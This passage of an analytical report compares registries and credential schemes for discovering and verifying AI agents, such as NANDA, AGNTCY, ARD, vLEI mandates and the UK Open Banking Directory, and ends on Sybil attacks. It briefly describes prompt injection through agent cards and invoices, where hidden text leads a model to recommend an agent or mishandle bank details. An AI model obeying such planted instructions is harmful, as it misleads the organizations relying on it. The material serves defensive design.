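The first index Project NANDA deployed was simpler. According to *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025), it had a website and an API, supported sign-in with a Google account, and controlled who owned each entry. A Google account is easy to get, so signing in with one is weak evidence of who operates an agent.

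### A narrower NANDA for agents without a domain record

A year later, the project had narrowed its scope. In *Registry-Assisted Discovery for AI Agents and Workloads Without DNS Discovery Anchors* (July 2026), Raskar, Sharaf and Chari drop the plan for connected directories from their specification and accept that a company able to publish its agents through its own domain doesn't need NANDA. The draft is for everyone else, such as small firms on rented websites and people who have only an e-mail address.

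In one example, a bakery owns the domain moon-bakery.example. Another firm hosts its agent card and a cloud company runs the agent, so neither address shows a connection with the bakery. The bakery puts a proof file on its existing website. The registry checks the file and records that orders@moon-bakery.example is linked to that card. For a person with an e-mail address, the proof has to cover the mailbox itself, because someone who controls the domain example.net is not necessarily John at example.net.

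This version suits a receiving organization better because a lookup starts from an exact identity, not a skill. The manufacturer could look up invoices@supplier.example and get the card the supplier authorized, with evidence of that authority, an expiry date and an address for checking revocation. The manufacturer should examine the evidence itself because, as Raskar, Sharaf and Chari write, an entry is not authoritative merely because a registry serves it.

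They also want registries to withhold a name until the applicant has proved its authority, to check for names that resemble others, and to avoid giving organizations' names to whoever asks first. A registry must not transfer an entry because of a brand claim or an unauthenticated support request. These rules would stop a thief from taking invoices@supplier.example, but they might not stop one who owns payments-supplier.example.com and registers a name under it.

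The draft still doesn't guarantee a link between the record and the caller. It recommends that the evidence include a key or a fingerprint of the card "when possible", but does not require either. Without a key in the record, the manufacturer can't test the caller directly and has to call back the agent on the card instead. A successful lookup does not authorize a call or a payment, and the draft leaves those decisions to other checks.

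### AGNTCY's records and the distributed hash table

AGNTCY's directory has no central index. Muscariello and Polic (2026), in *Agent Directory Service*, describe a network of servers that different organizations run, each holding some of the records. A record enters the network in four steps:

1. The supplier describes its agent in a common format and picks its skills from a fixed tree of terms. One branch, for example, runs from natural language processing through text analysis to sentiment analysis.
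2. The storage software computes a SHA-256 fingerprint of the record, and this fingerprint becomes the record's name.
3. The supplier signs the record through Sigstore, a service for signing software. It logs in with a GitHub, Google or Microsoft account and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes. The signature stays in storage next to the record.
4. The server announces to the network which skills go with the fingerprint and which server has the record.

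The network stores these announcements in a distributed hash table, a lookup table that many computers share without anyone in charge. AGNTCY uses a version called Kademlia. Every computer has a number, and a hash function turns every search term into a number of the same length. The distance between two numbers a and b is a ⊕ b, the number whose binary digits are 1 where those of a and b differ and 0 where they agree.

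For example, with four-digit binary numbers, a search term at 1011 is at distance 0010, or 2, from computer 1001 and at distance 1000, or 8, from computer 0011. The computers closest to a term store its entry. A searcher asks the closest computers it knows, they reply with others that are closer, and it asks those in turn. Each round typically matches at least one more leading digit of the term's number, so a search among n computers takes at most about log₂ n rounds, or about 20 for a million computers.

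A client that wants an invoicing agent looks up the invoicing skill and gets a list of fingerprints of agent records. It looks up each fingerprint to find the servers that have the record, downloads a copy, and computes the copy's fingerprint. If the two fingerprints match, the copy is unaltered, so the client can safely download it from a server it has no reason to trust.

However, the fingerprint can't be used to detect a missing record, and any computer in the table could leave out a competitor's entry. The fingerprint also doesn't guarantee that a record is true. One of the draft's sample records gives an agent an accuracy of 94 percent and a rating of 4.2. A signature would show which account published those numbers, but not whether anyone measured them.

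Muscariello and Polic write that an attacker can't impersonate a publisher without breaking into the publisher's account, but that holds only if the manufacturer knows which account belongs to the supplier. A thief can open a Google account with a plausible name and sign a record with it, and the signature will be valid. The manufacturer needs to get the supplier's account name from the contract or another source, just as it needs the supplier's real domain to use ANS.

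The receiver also relies on Sigstore and on the companies that run the logins. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, concede that this partly centralizes trust in a system meant to avoid it. They compare five registries and prefer decentralized designs, but this preference is not neutral, because some of the researchers work on NANDA or AGNTCY. They also say that the operator of an AGNTCY server can restrict which other servers may connect to it. This protects the network from unknown servers but does not check the agents listed in the records.

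A record's name is its fingerprint, so editing the record changes its name. To update its agent, the supplier publishes a new record, which may point back to the old one. Readable labels can move from one record to another, so a receiver that has approved an agent should save the fingerprint rather than the label.

The weak point of this arrangement is withdrawing a record. Muscariello and Polic apparently set out no procedure for doing so, and any server that has copied the record can keep offering it. If the supplier retires its agent after a break-in, the old record will still have a matching fingerprint and a valid signature.

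### The MCP Registry's central catalog

The official MCP Registry is the most conventional of these systems. It lists MCP servers, programs that give agents access to tools or data. According to Singh and colleagues, a publisher runs a command-line tool, logs in with GitHub, and uploads a small file describing the server. If the server's name starts with a domain written backwards, as in com.microsoft, the publisher must also prove control of that domain, either by adding a code to its DNS records or by placing proof on its website, to be checked over HTTP.

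Anyone may read the catalog, but in practice a small number of client programs fetch the entries at intervals, from the registry or a private mirror, and serve their users from a saved copy. This keeps the load on the registry low, but users may still see the old version of an entry for some time after the registry has changed or removed it.

The check on names prevents an attacker from publishing under com.microsoft, but it does not cover what a server does, so an attacker who publishes a malicious server under their own domain passes every check at entry. The registry holds only descriptions and does not scan the software itself, which is stored in public collections such as npm and PyPI. Singh and colleagues count the absence of executable code as a security advantage because it gives attackers less to exploit. That is true for the registry, but its users still have to examine the software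 or rely on the collection it came from.

The publisher, the registry's keeper, and anyone who takes over the publisher's GitHub account can change an entry. Whoever runs a mirror can change its copy. Singh and colleagues don't mention a publisher's signature on the entry that would expose such a change, so a client has to trust GitHub, the keeper, and any mirror in between.

The larger problem for the manufacturer is that the catalog lists servers, while the manufacturer needs to check the client. If the supplier's agent contacts the manufacturer's payment system through MCP, the agent is the client and would not have an entry, though the payment system might have one as the server.

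### Agentic Resource Discovery

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) works much like web search, without a central catalog. Google, Microsoft, GitHub and others published the first draft in June 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec*). The August revision, *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026), is still a proposal.

A company lists agents and tools in a file at a fixed path on its website. Each entry has a name, a type, a description, and a link to the agent or tool. *AI Catalog Standard*, which describes the file format, gives the example of a company called Acme Systems that lists a tool for extracting text from scanned documents. Search services collect these files, index them and answer queries, and one service can refer a client to another. Bu, Guha and Smith want search to happen outside the language model because a model can't take in the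 descriptions of thousands of tools every time it needs one.

Every entry's name contains its publisher's domain, as in "urn:air:supplier.example:invoices". A publisher may add a trust manifest, a block of data that gives the publisher's identity and can include a list of audits and a signature. According to *ARD Trust Manifest*, a page of notes on the June draft, a client must reject an entry if the domain in the identity differs from the domain in the name.

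That match proves nothing by itself, because a thief could publish an entry under supplier.example's name on another website and type supplier.example into the identity as well. The client must also check either that the file came from supplier.example or that a key belonging to supplier.example signed the manifest. But publishers may leave out the signature, and even the whole manifest. A signature also gives less protection if the client fetches the key from the same website as the file, since an intruder there could replace both.

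ARD leaves all these checks to the search service, which decides what to admit, and the client, which decides what to verify. A search service can also alter its copy of an entry or omit the entry. Results come with a relevance score, which the specification forbids anyone to treat as a measure of trust. When Google published *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*, its Agent Registry could not yet authenticate publishers as they joined, though Google expected to add this soon.

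Supporters of a rival specification called AID argue in *ARD finds AID proves* that ARD's identity options fail when two organizations meet for the first time, because they assume an earlier arrangement. This is true of identifiers from a company's internal system, which mean nothing to an outside organization, but ARD also accepts identities based on a web domain, which an outside organization can look up.

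Under AID, a domain publishes a public key, and an agent that a client is about to call signs a fresh challenge with the matching private key. The manufacturer needs the caller to sign the challenge instead. ARD does not provide this test because, according to IETF's *AGTP-ARD* (2026), it leaves authentication to whichever protocol carries the call.

Few companies have published a catalog. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026) describes a July probe of 37,751 reachable domains, drawn mainly from a list of companies that offer APIs. Only nine owners had published a catalog, though such companies should be more likely than most to do so. Of the eleven organizations that ARD names as contributors, two had a catalog on any of the group's 127 domains. Every referral between search services led to another index run by the same operator, so the federation had no working links between organizations.

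### An agent root, with measured speeds

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, September 2026) describes a more centralized plan. Most of the researchers work at the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the .cn domain, and one works at Alibaba Cloud. The design has three layers. An Agent Root keeps the list of approved registries, the registries admit agents, and resolvers copy the registries' records and answer searches.

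An agent's name combines its own identifier with the suffix of its registry. For example, an agent from abc.com that registers under atiagent.cn is named "abc.com.atiagent.cn". The registry first uses DNS to check that the registrant controls abc.com. It then issues certificates and adds the registration to a transparency log, much as in ANS. It also publishes DNS records and a description of the agent's abilities.

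The part before the suffix can be an account number from a platform or the fingerprint of a key instead of a domain, in which case the registry uses a different test. A receiver therefore has to find out which test the registry used for a name before relying on the name.

The root holds no records of individual agents, but it can remove a whole registry. If a registry turns malicious, the root announces this and resolvers stop using its records. This is quick, but it also cuts off every honest operator registered there. The receiver has to trust the root's choice of registries and each registry's checks.

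This design comes closer than the others in this section to verifying an incoming caller. It uses mutual TLS, so the manufacturer's server can check a caller much as it would under ANS and see whether the caller's name contains supplier.example. But like the ANS draft, the proposal describes the steps only for outgoing calls.

Zhang and colleagues are also the only ones here to report measured speeds. They ran each component of their prototype on its own server with two Intel E5-2650 processors and 32 GB of memory, and sent requests with the load-testing tool wrk.

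| Operation | Average time | 95 percent finished within | 99 percent finished within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering an agent | 58 ms | 127 ms | 153 ms |
| Finding an agent | 25 ms | 32 ms | 165 ms |
| Publishing its DNS records | 9 ms | 10 ms | 11 ms |
| Reviewing its name | 4 ms | 6 ms | 7 ms |

The prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations and 29,000 searches a second without slowing noticeably. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many agents were in the index, how many connections were open at once, or how long the test ran. The number of agents matters because searching a thousand records is much easier than searching a billion.

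The reported 58 milliseconds include the domain check. A real applicant has to publish a DNS record and wait for it to become visible, which usually takes seconds or minutes, so the figure probably covers only the software's work with that record already in place. At 19,000 registrations a second, the prototype would register 68 million agents an hour, while the ANS draft's target is 1,000 an hour, so the two figures can hardly describe the same work.

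In a separate case study, Zhang and colleagues took agents on Alibaba Cloud's Tongyi Qianwen platform through registration and discovery, but they don't give the number of agents. The study suggests that the steps work on a commercial platform, but it doesn't show how the system would cope with fraud or with registries that compete for customers. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a correctly registered agent may still misuse tools or produce unsafe results.

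### What gets into catalogs that nobody vets

The best evidence here comes from agent cards, which anyone with a website can publish without an admission check. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found 310 valid cards and judged 28 of them (9 percent) suspicious or malicious based on their wording.

Checking domain control would not have kept those 28 cards out. Each card was hosted on the domain it described, so its publisher controlled that domain unless someone had broken into the website. The cards would have passed both the MCP Registry's name check and ARD's domain-matching rule. These checks stop people from using someone else's name, but the problem with these cards was their text.

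To exclude such cards, a catalog's operator would have to read cards before admitting them or remove them after complaints. Clients can also protect themselves by treating every description as untrusted data and keeping it separate from the instructions they give a model, as Raskar, Sharaf and Chari recommend. Otherwise, the model may follow an instruction in a card to recommend that card's agent.

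Out-of-date entries are a more ordinary problem. API Evangelist graded the nine ARD catalogs and found that none fully met the specifications, though four passed ARD's official test. Two of the five that failed used an old name format that ARD had prescribed and then changed without a numbered release to alert publishers. The top-rated catalog still had a note saying its signature would be added later. The public search service in ARD's examples no longer had a working address.

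Nine catalogs are too few for a reliable error rate, and API Evangelist was not looking for fraud. But all nine publishers were motivated enough to adopt a new standard within weeks, and some of their catalogs already didn't match it. A receiving organization should expect more errors in catalogs that have been online for years and check when someone last confirmed an entry.

The table below compares the designs from the manufacturer's side. An outbound service is one the manufacturer wants to call, and an inbound caller is an agent that contacts the manufacturer.

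| Design | Check at entry | Who signs | Withdrawal | Inbound caller or outbound service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NANDA, 2025 design | An approved issuer must sign the facts. The early working index used Google sign-in | The index signs the pointer, and issuers sign the facts | An issuer revokes its credential, or the record expires | Outbound, unless the facts lead to a key that the caller can prove it holds |
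| NANDA, July 2026 draft | Proof of control over a domain, mailbox or account | The draft leaves the form of proof open | The registry marks the entry as revoked, or it expires | Inbound if the record includes a key. Otherwise the manufacturer can contact the listed agent |
| AGNTCY | No check of the operator beyond the account used to sign | The publisher, through a GitHub, Google or Microsoft account | Apparently no procedure, and copies can remain | Outbound only |
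| MCP Registry | A GitHub login, plus a DNS or HTTP check for domain names | No publisher's signature in the 2025 account | The keeper can remove an entry, but saved copies last longer | Outbound only |
| ARD | Each search service sets its own | The publisher, if it chooses to | The publisher deletes the entry, and search services drop it when they next collect the file | Outbound only |
| Agent root | Control of a domain, or another test for other identifiers | Certificate authorities sign the agent's certificates | The operator unregisters the agent, or the root removes the whole registry | Both, if the manufacturer's server demands the caller's certificate |

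## How can a directory show what an agent is accredited for?

A directory that checks names or domains shows the manufacturer who it may be dealing with, but not what that party is fit or allowed to do. Suppose the supplier's invoicing agent asks for the $50,000 to be paid into a new bank account. The agent's domain matches the contract, and it holds the right key. The manufacturer still has no evidence that anyone competent has examined how the agent handles bank details, or that the supplier allowed it to change them.

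A directory can hold evidence of an agent's accreditation as signed statements attached to its entry. A label such as "verified" or "certified" may stand for quite different statements, so a receiving organization should find out who made each statement and who would be accountable for it.

### Four kinds of statement

The examples in this table are invented.

| Statement | Example | Who makes it | Who is answerable if it is wrong |
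|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own claim | "Our agent never changes bank details" | The supplier | The supplier, if a contract or the law on false statements covers the claim |
| A test result | The agent handled 98 of 100 sample invoices correctly | A testing firm, or the supplier itself | The tester, for running and reporting the test properly, but usually nobody for what the agent does later |
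| An audit report | The supplier's controls on payment data worked over the past year | An accountant or other auditor | The auditor, for careless work, though often only towards the client and named readers |
| A license or role | The firm may start payments for its customers | A regulator or other authority | The authority for its register, and the firm for its conduct |

The operator's claim is weak evidence, but it may be the most useful kind after a loss, because the manufacturer already has a contract with the supplier and can have the claim included in it.

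A test result describes how a program performed on the day of the test. A tester who honestly reports that it got 98 out of 100 invoices right is not promising that it will get the next one right.

Audit reports usually cover a company's procedures. In a SOC 2 audit, for example, an accountant examines how a service company protects the data it handles. The report is normally meant for a limited group of readers, and anyone outside that group who relies on it may have no claim against the accountant.

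A license is a permission, and if the authority that granted it withdraws it, the licensed activity becomes illegal for that firm. But a license doesn't mean that anyone has found the firm's software reliable. In many countries, including Britain, the law protects regulators from claims over honest mistakes, so a manufacturer that lost money would normally have to recover it from the firm.

### The chain from an authority to an agent

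An outside statement reaches an agent in three steps:

1. An authority accredits an issuer. A national accreditation body might approve an audit firm for security audits.
2. The issuer signs a statement about the operator. The audit firm signs a credential stating that the supplier passed.
3. The operator binds the statement to an agent. The supplier signs another credential that contains the agent's public key and lists what the agent may do for the supplier.

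The manufacturer chooses the authority as its trust anchor. It then checks each signature down the chain until it reaches the key the caller has just proved it holds.

The chain can fail even if every signature is valid. The audit firm may be approved for food safety but not for computer security. The audit may cover the supplier's parent company, or another company with nearly the same name. The audit firm may have lost its approval last year, leaving the manufacturer to decide whether to accept its earlier reports.

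The binding between operator and agent is the weakest link because the supplier makes it alone. Regulators and auditors mostly examine firms, and a firm that has passed can extend its good standing to any program, even one it has just installed. The manufacturer gets useful confirmation that the supplier accepts responsibility for the agent, but the auditor has never seen it.

Some projects try to make this link easier to check. Vouched, an identity verification company, donated one such framework, now called KYA-OS ("Know Your Agent Operating System"), to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026. With it, an operator gives its agent permission through a signed credential with explicit limits. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of conformance. The lowest accepts ordinary login tokens so that companies can start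 immediately, and full support for delegation credentials and revocation begins at the middle level. A receiver told that a caller "supports KYA-OS" should therefore check which level.

### Legal Entity Identifiers and their verifiable form

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a registered organization. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) manages the system, under the supervision of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions. An auditor who includes the LEI in a report makes clear which of several similarly named companies passed. The LEI does not prove who a caller is, because the codes are public and a thief can enter the supplier's.

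The verifiable LEI (vLEI) adds keys and signatures. Its chain runs as follows:

1. GLEIF approves companies as qualified vLEI issuers. The current rules are in GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026).
2. A qualified issuer gives an organization a credential that ties its LEI to a key the organization controls. GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) provides for identity checks on the people who represent the organization, which the issuer or an outside service can carry out.
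3. People in the organization receive credentials for their roles. A role may be an official one, such as chief financial officer, or one that the organization defines itself.

This chain ends with a person. GLEIF wants every agent to carry proof of the organization it acts for, its authority and the limits of that authority. GLEIF's working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (September 2026) proposes an additional link, the Agent Mandate Credential. An officer would issue it to an agent's key, and it would list the permitted actions, the maximum amount, the permitted counterparties and the period of validity.

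In the paper's example, a chief financial officer allows a treasury agent to exchange currencies up to a limit. The agent sends its bank or payment company an instruction along with all the credentials from the LEI down to the mandate. The recipient checks each signature, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate, and compares the transaction with the limits before it pays.

The same method would work for the manufacturer. The supplier's finance chief could issue a mandate that lets the invoicing agent bill this manufacturer for up to $60,000 at a time until the end of the year, but not change bank details. The manufacturer could then accept the invoice and refuse the new account without judging how trustworthy the agent seems. It should check every credential in the chain, because the finance chief may have left the company while the agent's mandate still appears valid.

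However, a mandate differs from an accreditation because it comes from the operator and shows what the supplier has allowed the agent to do, not whether the agent does it well.

The Agent Mandate Credential also doesn't exist yet in a usable form. GLEIF's paper leaves a future working group to decide its exact format, a standard way for payment companies to check it, and whether an agent may pass its mandate on to other agents. The paper outlines a pilot for supplier payments but reports no results from one. GLEIF runs the system the proposal depends on, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether the proposal is needed, although the paper states that its contents are not GLEIF's official position.

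The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, used the vLEI in Project Aperta, a prototype for sharing financial data across borders. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* reports that commercial banks and financial technology firms took part in the tests. GLEIF presents AI agents as a possible later use, so the project is evidence that institutions can exchange these credentials but not that agents can use them safely.

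### Asking a registry whether an operator is authorized

A caller presents its own credentials, but the receiver can also query the authority's registry directly. *ToIP Trust Registry Query Protocol (TRQP) v2.0* (O'Donnell, Kesselman and Reed, 2026) defines a common format for these queries. The receiver asks whether authority A has authorized entity B to take action X on resource Y, and the query must specify all four.

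For example, a receiver could ask whether the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators has authorized a particular state's motor vehicle department to issue driver's licenses. The registry returns true or false and the time of the check. This format especially suits the top of the accreditation chain, where the manufacturer could ask whether an accreditation body has authorized the audit firm to issue security certificates.

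A query may also include a past date. If an audit firm has lost its approval, the manufacturer can use the date to check whether the firm was approved on the day it signed the supplier's report.

Another type of query checks whether one authority recognizes another. In the specification's example, France recognizes Germany as the authority for German passports. A manufacturer in France could use such a query when a German supplier has a certificate from a German body, provided that the French body has recorded that it recognizes the German one.

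The answer depends on the authority's rulebook, which the specification calls a governance framework. The authority must make sure others can find it. The receiver should read it, because "authorized to audit" may require a week on site under one rulebook and an online form under another. Rulebooks may also use the same words for different actions and resources.

Almost anyone can be an authority. O'Donnell and colleagues mention governments, companies, universities, churches and online communities. A thief could set up a "Global Invoicing Authority" whose registry correctly lists the thief as authorized, so the protocol can't protect a manufacturer that lets the caller choose the authority.

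A positive answer also doesn't establish who is calling, and the manufacturer still has to make the caller prove that it belongs to the entity in the query. Version 2.0 postpones queries about delegation, so there is no standard way to query whether the supplier has passed its authorization on to this agent.

Early users have no official test suite to show whether two companies' software will work together, and the standard reply has no field for a signature. The encrypted connection protects the reply in transit, but if the supplier later disputes the reply, the manufacturer has only its own record of what the registry sent. GLEIF raises the same issue for payments and calls for work on a minimal record of what was verified, who verified it and under which conditions.

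### The UK Open Banking Directory

Britain already has a directory that links a regulator's decision to a program making a call. If a customer agrees, open banking rules require a bank to let authorized outside firms read the customer's account data or start payments from the account. The bank is the receiving organization, and the caller is software from a firm the bank may never have dealt with.

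The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator, decides which firms may do this. Open Banking Limited runs the directory that lets software use those decisions. *Directory Services FAQs*, which the organization wrote under its earlier name, OBIE, states that regulators, not banks, authorize the callers.

To enroll, a firm supplies its company number, registered address, regulator's authorization and, if it has one, its LEI, according to Open Banking Limited. Staff check the firm's permissions on the FCA's register. They also contact a director or company secretary listed at Companies House, the national company register, to confirm that the applicants represent the firm. An outside agency then checks the applicants' identity documents, and Open Banking Limited describes a meeting in person or by video to complete the check. The process can take a few weeks. Contacting a listed director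 guards against impersonation in the same way as phoning a supplier on the number in the contract, because a thief who fills in the form can't choose whom staff contact.

OBIE's directory lists firms and their software separately. Its *Directory 2.0 Technical Overview v1.7* (2024) calls an application's record a software statement. One type of certificate that the directory issues contains the identifiers of both the firm and the software.

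When the software calls a bank, both sides present certificates. The bank checks the caller's certificate and can find out whether it is still valid in four ways. It can contact the certificate authority's live status service, download a list of revoked certificates, look for the key in the directory's list of active keys, or look up the firm's status in the directory. A sample lookup for a payment returns a match only if all of the following hold:

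- The firm has a software statement with the identifier in question.
- That software statement is active.
- A regulator's authorization covers Great Britain.
- The authorization includes the role of starting payments.
- The authorization is still active.

A firm that may only read accounts therefore fails the check for payments, even if its certificate is valid. Even a firm with the payment role needs the customer to approve each payment.

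If a firm loses a role, the directory removes that role from all of the firm's software. If someone revokes a software statement, the directory marks the statement inactive, moves its keys to a public list of inactive keys, and revokes the certificates it issued for that software. A bank that checks any of these sources will refuse the call.

The speed depends on when the directory learns of the change. In the FAQs, which mostly date from about 2020, OBIE says it checks uploaded certificates every ten minutes but checks firms' regulatory status by hand once a day. A firm that lost its license just after the daily check could have appeared authorized for almost 24 hours. OBIE was working on automatic checks at the time, so the delay may be shorter now. Some certificates also list the roles a firm held on the day of issue, so a bank that checks only the certificate for a firm's role may rely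 on outdated information.

The system is widely used but has few members. Open Banking Limited's August figures, apparently for 2026, show 326 regulated providers, of which 88 hold customers' accounts and 238 are third parties. Only 140 had a service live with customers. In January, Open Banking Limited (2026) reported more than 16.5 million user connections and 145 authorized third-party providers. That count is lower than the 238 in the August figures and may leave out firms without a live service.

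Weeks of manual checks are feasible for a few hundred firms that each serve many customers, but they would be hard to justify for every small supplier that sends an invoice twice a year. The process could be painful even for regulated firms. One firm told OBIE in 2019 that it had needed nine months to obtain a European certificate, and had flown the certificate company's chief executive to Portugal to get it.

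### What would change if the caller were an agent

If a payment firm in the directory replaced its app with an AI agent, the bank would still see the same firm, the same role and a valid certificate, and all its checks would pass. The FCA authorizes the firm, and the technical overview describes no test of what the software does. If the firm later switched to a different model, nothing in the directory would have to change.

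The firm would remain responsible for the agent's payments, which is the directory's main benefit here. But a bank would probably want three additions. The software statement should show that the caller is an agent, so that the bank can set a lower payment limit. The agent should carry a mandate with the amount, the payee and an expiry date, because the permission "may start payments" is far too broad for a program that chooses its own steps. The withdrawal of a license should take effect within minutes, because an agent that makes one payment a second could make 86,400 in a day.

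Short-lived agents would need another arrangement. GLEIF expects agents to work in groups, exist for limited periods and need new or changed credentials at short notice. A directory that takes weeks to enroll a firm can't enroll each of these agents. It could list the firm and let the firm issue credentials to its own agents, but the directory's careful checks would then cover the firm and not the agent making the call.

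The Open Banking Directory works because the law defines a small number of roles and requires firms to hold one. No regulator licenses firms to send invoices, so the manufacturer would have no role to look up. An industry association could define such a role in a rulebook, but suppliers could ignore it unless the law or enough customers required it.

### Proposals for accrediting the agent itself

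ANS leaves accreditation to third parties. An operator may publish a trust card, a signed file about its agent that can include third parties' claims. Courtney and colleagues list SOC 2 reports, certificates of compliance with the US health privacy law HIPAA, and inventories of an agent's software components as examples. Companies that score agents can use these claims in their ratings.

Receivers still lack a way to tell which issuers deserve attention. Courtney and colleagues leave the standard types of claims and the accreditation of issuers to future work. Until someone does that work, a card could carry a report from a large accounting firm next to one from a company the operator recently founded, and software would have no agreed basis for treating them differently. Most of the examples would also describe the company or its components rather than how well the agent does its job.

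*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes testing the agent directly. The agent's creator first declares what it can do and chooses matching test rules from a shared library. The agent carries out a sample task in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can sign a statement of what code ran there. Several verifiers compare the output and the execution records with the rules. If enough of them agree, the system stores the proof on a blockchain and gives the agent the status "Verified".

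This is better than an operator's description of its own agent, but the status means less than its name suggests, because the creator chooses the rules and an agent that passed an easy test gets the same status as one that passed a hard test. A receiver should look up the rules behind the status.

One sample task is also very little evidence. If an agent fails at a rate p and its attempts are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the results leave reasonably possible:

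| Tests passed without a failure | Failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 95 percent |
| 100 | Up to about 3 percent |
| 300 | Up to about 1 percent |

Even these figures apply only if the test tasks resemble real ones. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice is trying to create a case that the test didn't include.

Goenka and colleagues report no experiments. They leave measurements of speed and cost to future work, along with a study of attacks such as fake capability claims and corrupt verifiers. It is therefore unknown whether a "Verified" agent in their system would fail less often than an unverified one.

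*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) limits what an agent may do. A registry signs an identity card containing the agent's identifier, its public key and S_max, the full set of permissions the agent may ever have. Before signing, the registry checks the developer's signature, a fingerprint of the code and the operator's login with a service such as Google or GitHub. It also checks that the requested permissions don't exceed the maximum the developer declared.

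Permissions can then only shrink. If an agent passes work to a second agent, the second agent's permissions must be a subset of its own, and a receiver's policy can narrow them further. Suppose the supplier's agent has permission to send invoices and change bank details, but the manufacturer allows outside agents only to send invoices. The supplier's agent can then only send invoices during that session. A mistake in a policy later in the chain can't give the agent a permission that its card lacks.

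Separate credentials cover the agent's skills, which are packages of code it can use. The skill's distributor signs each credential for a particular agent, so another agent can't present it. The receiver checks who issued the credential, which agent it belongs to, whether it is still current, and whether the skill needs more permissions than the card allows.

The system permissions in the paper cover technical actions, such as reading files or fetching data from a network. Labels such as "legal-review" and "financial-analysis" only help with searching and grant no rights. The supplier and the manufacturer would still have to agree on what a "change bank details" permission means. The registry also doesn't check whether the developer's declared maximum is sensible. An InterSAGE card can therefore prove that an agent lacks a permission, but it can't show that it uses its permissions competently.

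Zou and colleagues describe their work as a positioning paper and leave performance tests to later publications. They give figures only about the problem. One attack involved more than 824 malicious agent skills, and Cisco found that 26 percent of the agent skills it analyzed had security vulnerabilities. Signatures would show who distributed a bad skill and make it easier to block that distributor's other skills, but they wouldn't reveal that a newly signed skill is bad.

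### Does a test result survive a change of model or prompt?

A test result generally doesn't carry over to a changed agent, because an agent's behavior depends on its language model, its prompt, its tools and the information it receives. The supplier could change one line of the prompt to let its agent accept new bank details by e-mail. A test from last week would then no longer describe the agent's behavior on the point the manufacturer cares about most. Many changes will be harmless, but nobody knows which until someone repeats the relevant tests.

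The proposals differ in how well they detect such changes. ANS depends on the operator to declare a new version. In TessIndex, a changed description gets a new fingerprint and version number, and creators must renew their records periodically. However, Goenka and colleagues don't clearly require a new test after every change. An InterSAGE card contains a fingerprint of the code package, so new code won't match it.

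That fingerprint covers the model only if the model is part of the package. Many agents send their requests to a model on another company's servers, and that company can update the model without changing any of the supplier's files. Tests in trusted hardware are limited in the same way, because they can attest to the agent's own code but not to a remote model unless the model's provider offers similar proof. GLEIF treats this as an open problem for mandates too. Its paper ties a mandate to a certain configuration of the agent, but there is no established way to prove that the agent is running that configuration when it acts.

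A model update is less likely to invalidate a firm's licenses and audits, because they don't depend on a particular model. An audit could even help with this problem if it covered how the supplier approves changes: whether it repeats its tests after each model update, who can edit the prompt, and how quickly it can return to the previous version. The report would stay useful through many updates, as long as the supplier followed the procedure.

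For important requests, the manufacturer could ask the supplier for the date of the last test, the model and prompt versions tested, and a contractual duty to report changes. After each reported change, it could also run its own short test by sending the agent a few sample orders, including one with a false bank account. If the supplier can't provide this information, the manufacturer should treat the test result as applying to an earlier version of the agent and keep the payment limit low.

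## Can one operator pose as many independent agents?

Many small suppliers have no license, audit or test result to show. A receiving organization may want to know how a calling agent has treated others, and some directories publish ratings for this purpose. Suppose the manufacturer looks up a new supplier's invoicing agent and finds 200 ratings from other agents, averaging 95 out of 100. The ratings are reassuring if they came from 200 separate customers, but worthless if the supplier runs all 200 agents itself.

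In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent ones to gain influence or escape its record. A dishonest supplier could praise its own agent through 200 invented customers, cheat the manufacturer, and come back the next day as a new agent with no history.

### Why strangers can't prove that they are distinct

Cryptographic keys don't stop one operator from posing as many agents, because it can make as many key pairs as it likes. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) sets out the general argument in the context of peer-to-peer networks, where computers share storage or work without a central server.

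Without a trusted authority, a participant can either test newcomers itself or accept those for whom others vouch. The only test that can tell two newcomers apart is a task that one party couldn't do for both. For example, the participant could send each newcomer a different computing puzzle and allow a minute to solve it. Douceur shows two weaknesses in such tests:

- The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest newcomer. An attacker with ρ times that newcomer's computing power can solve ρ puzzles and obtain ρ identities.
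- All newcomers have to solve their puzzles at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can solve them one after another and obtain any number of identities.

Vouching is no safer, because if a participant accepts any identity that q accepted identities vouch for, an attacker who controls q accepted identities can add as many more as it likes. Even an attacker with one weak computer can get several identities accepted if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 100 honest participants and q = 5, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of five, and each group's vouching then gets its identity accepted, for a total of 20.

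To prevent all this, participants would need nearly equal resources. They would have to test all newcomers at the same moment and require more vouchers than there are dishonest parties in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system. The argument shows that an open system can't rule out a Sybil attack by itself, not that every such system will suffer one.

Some systems rely on an authority implicitly. Douceur points out that a network that identifies computers by domain name depends on ICANN. ANS does too, but one party can hold 200 domains, so separate domains don't prove separate operators. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, a certifying authority can eliminate Sybil attacks only if it gives each party exactly one identity. In practice, that takes a manual or in-person check, which may be costly.

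### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

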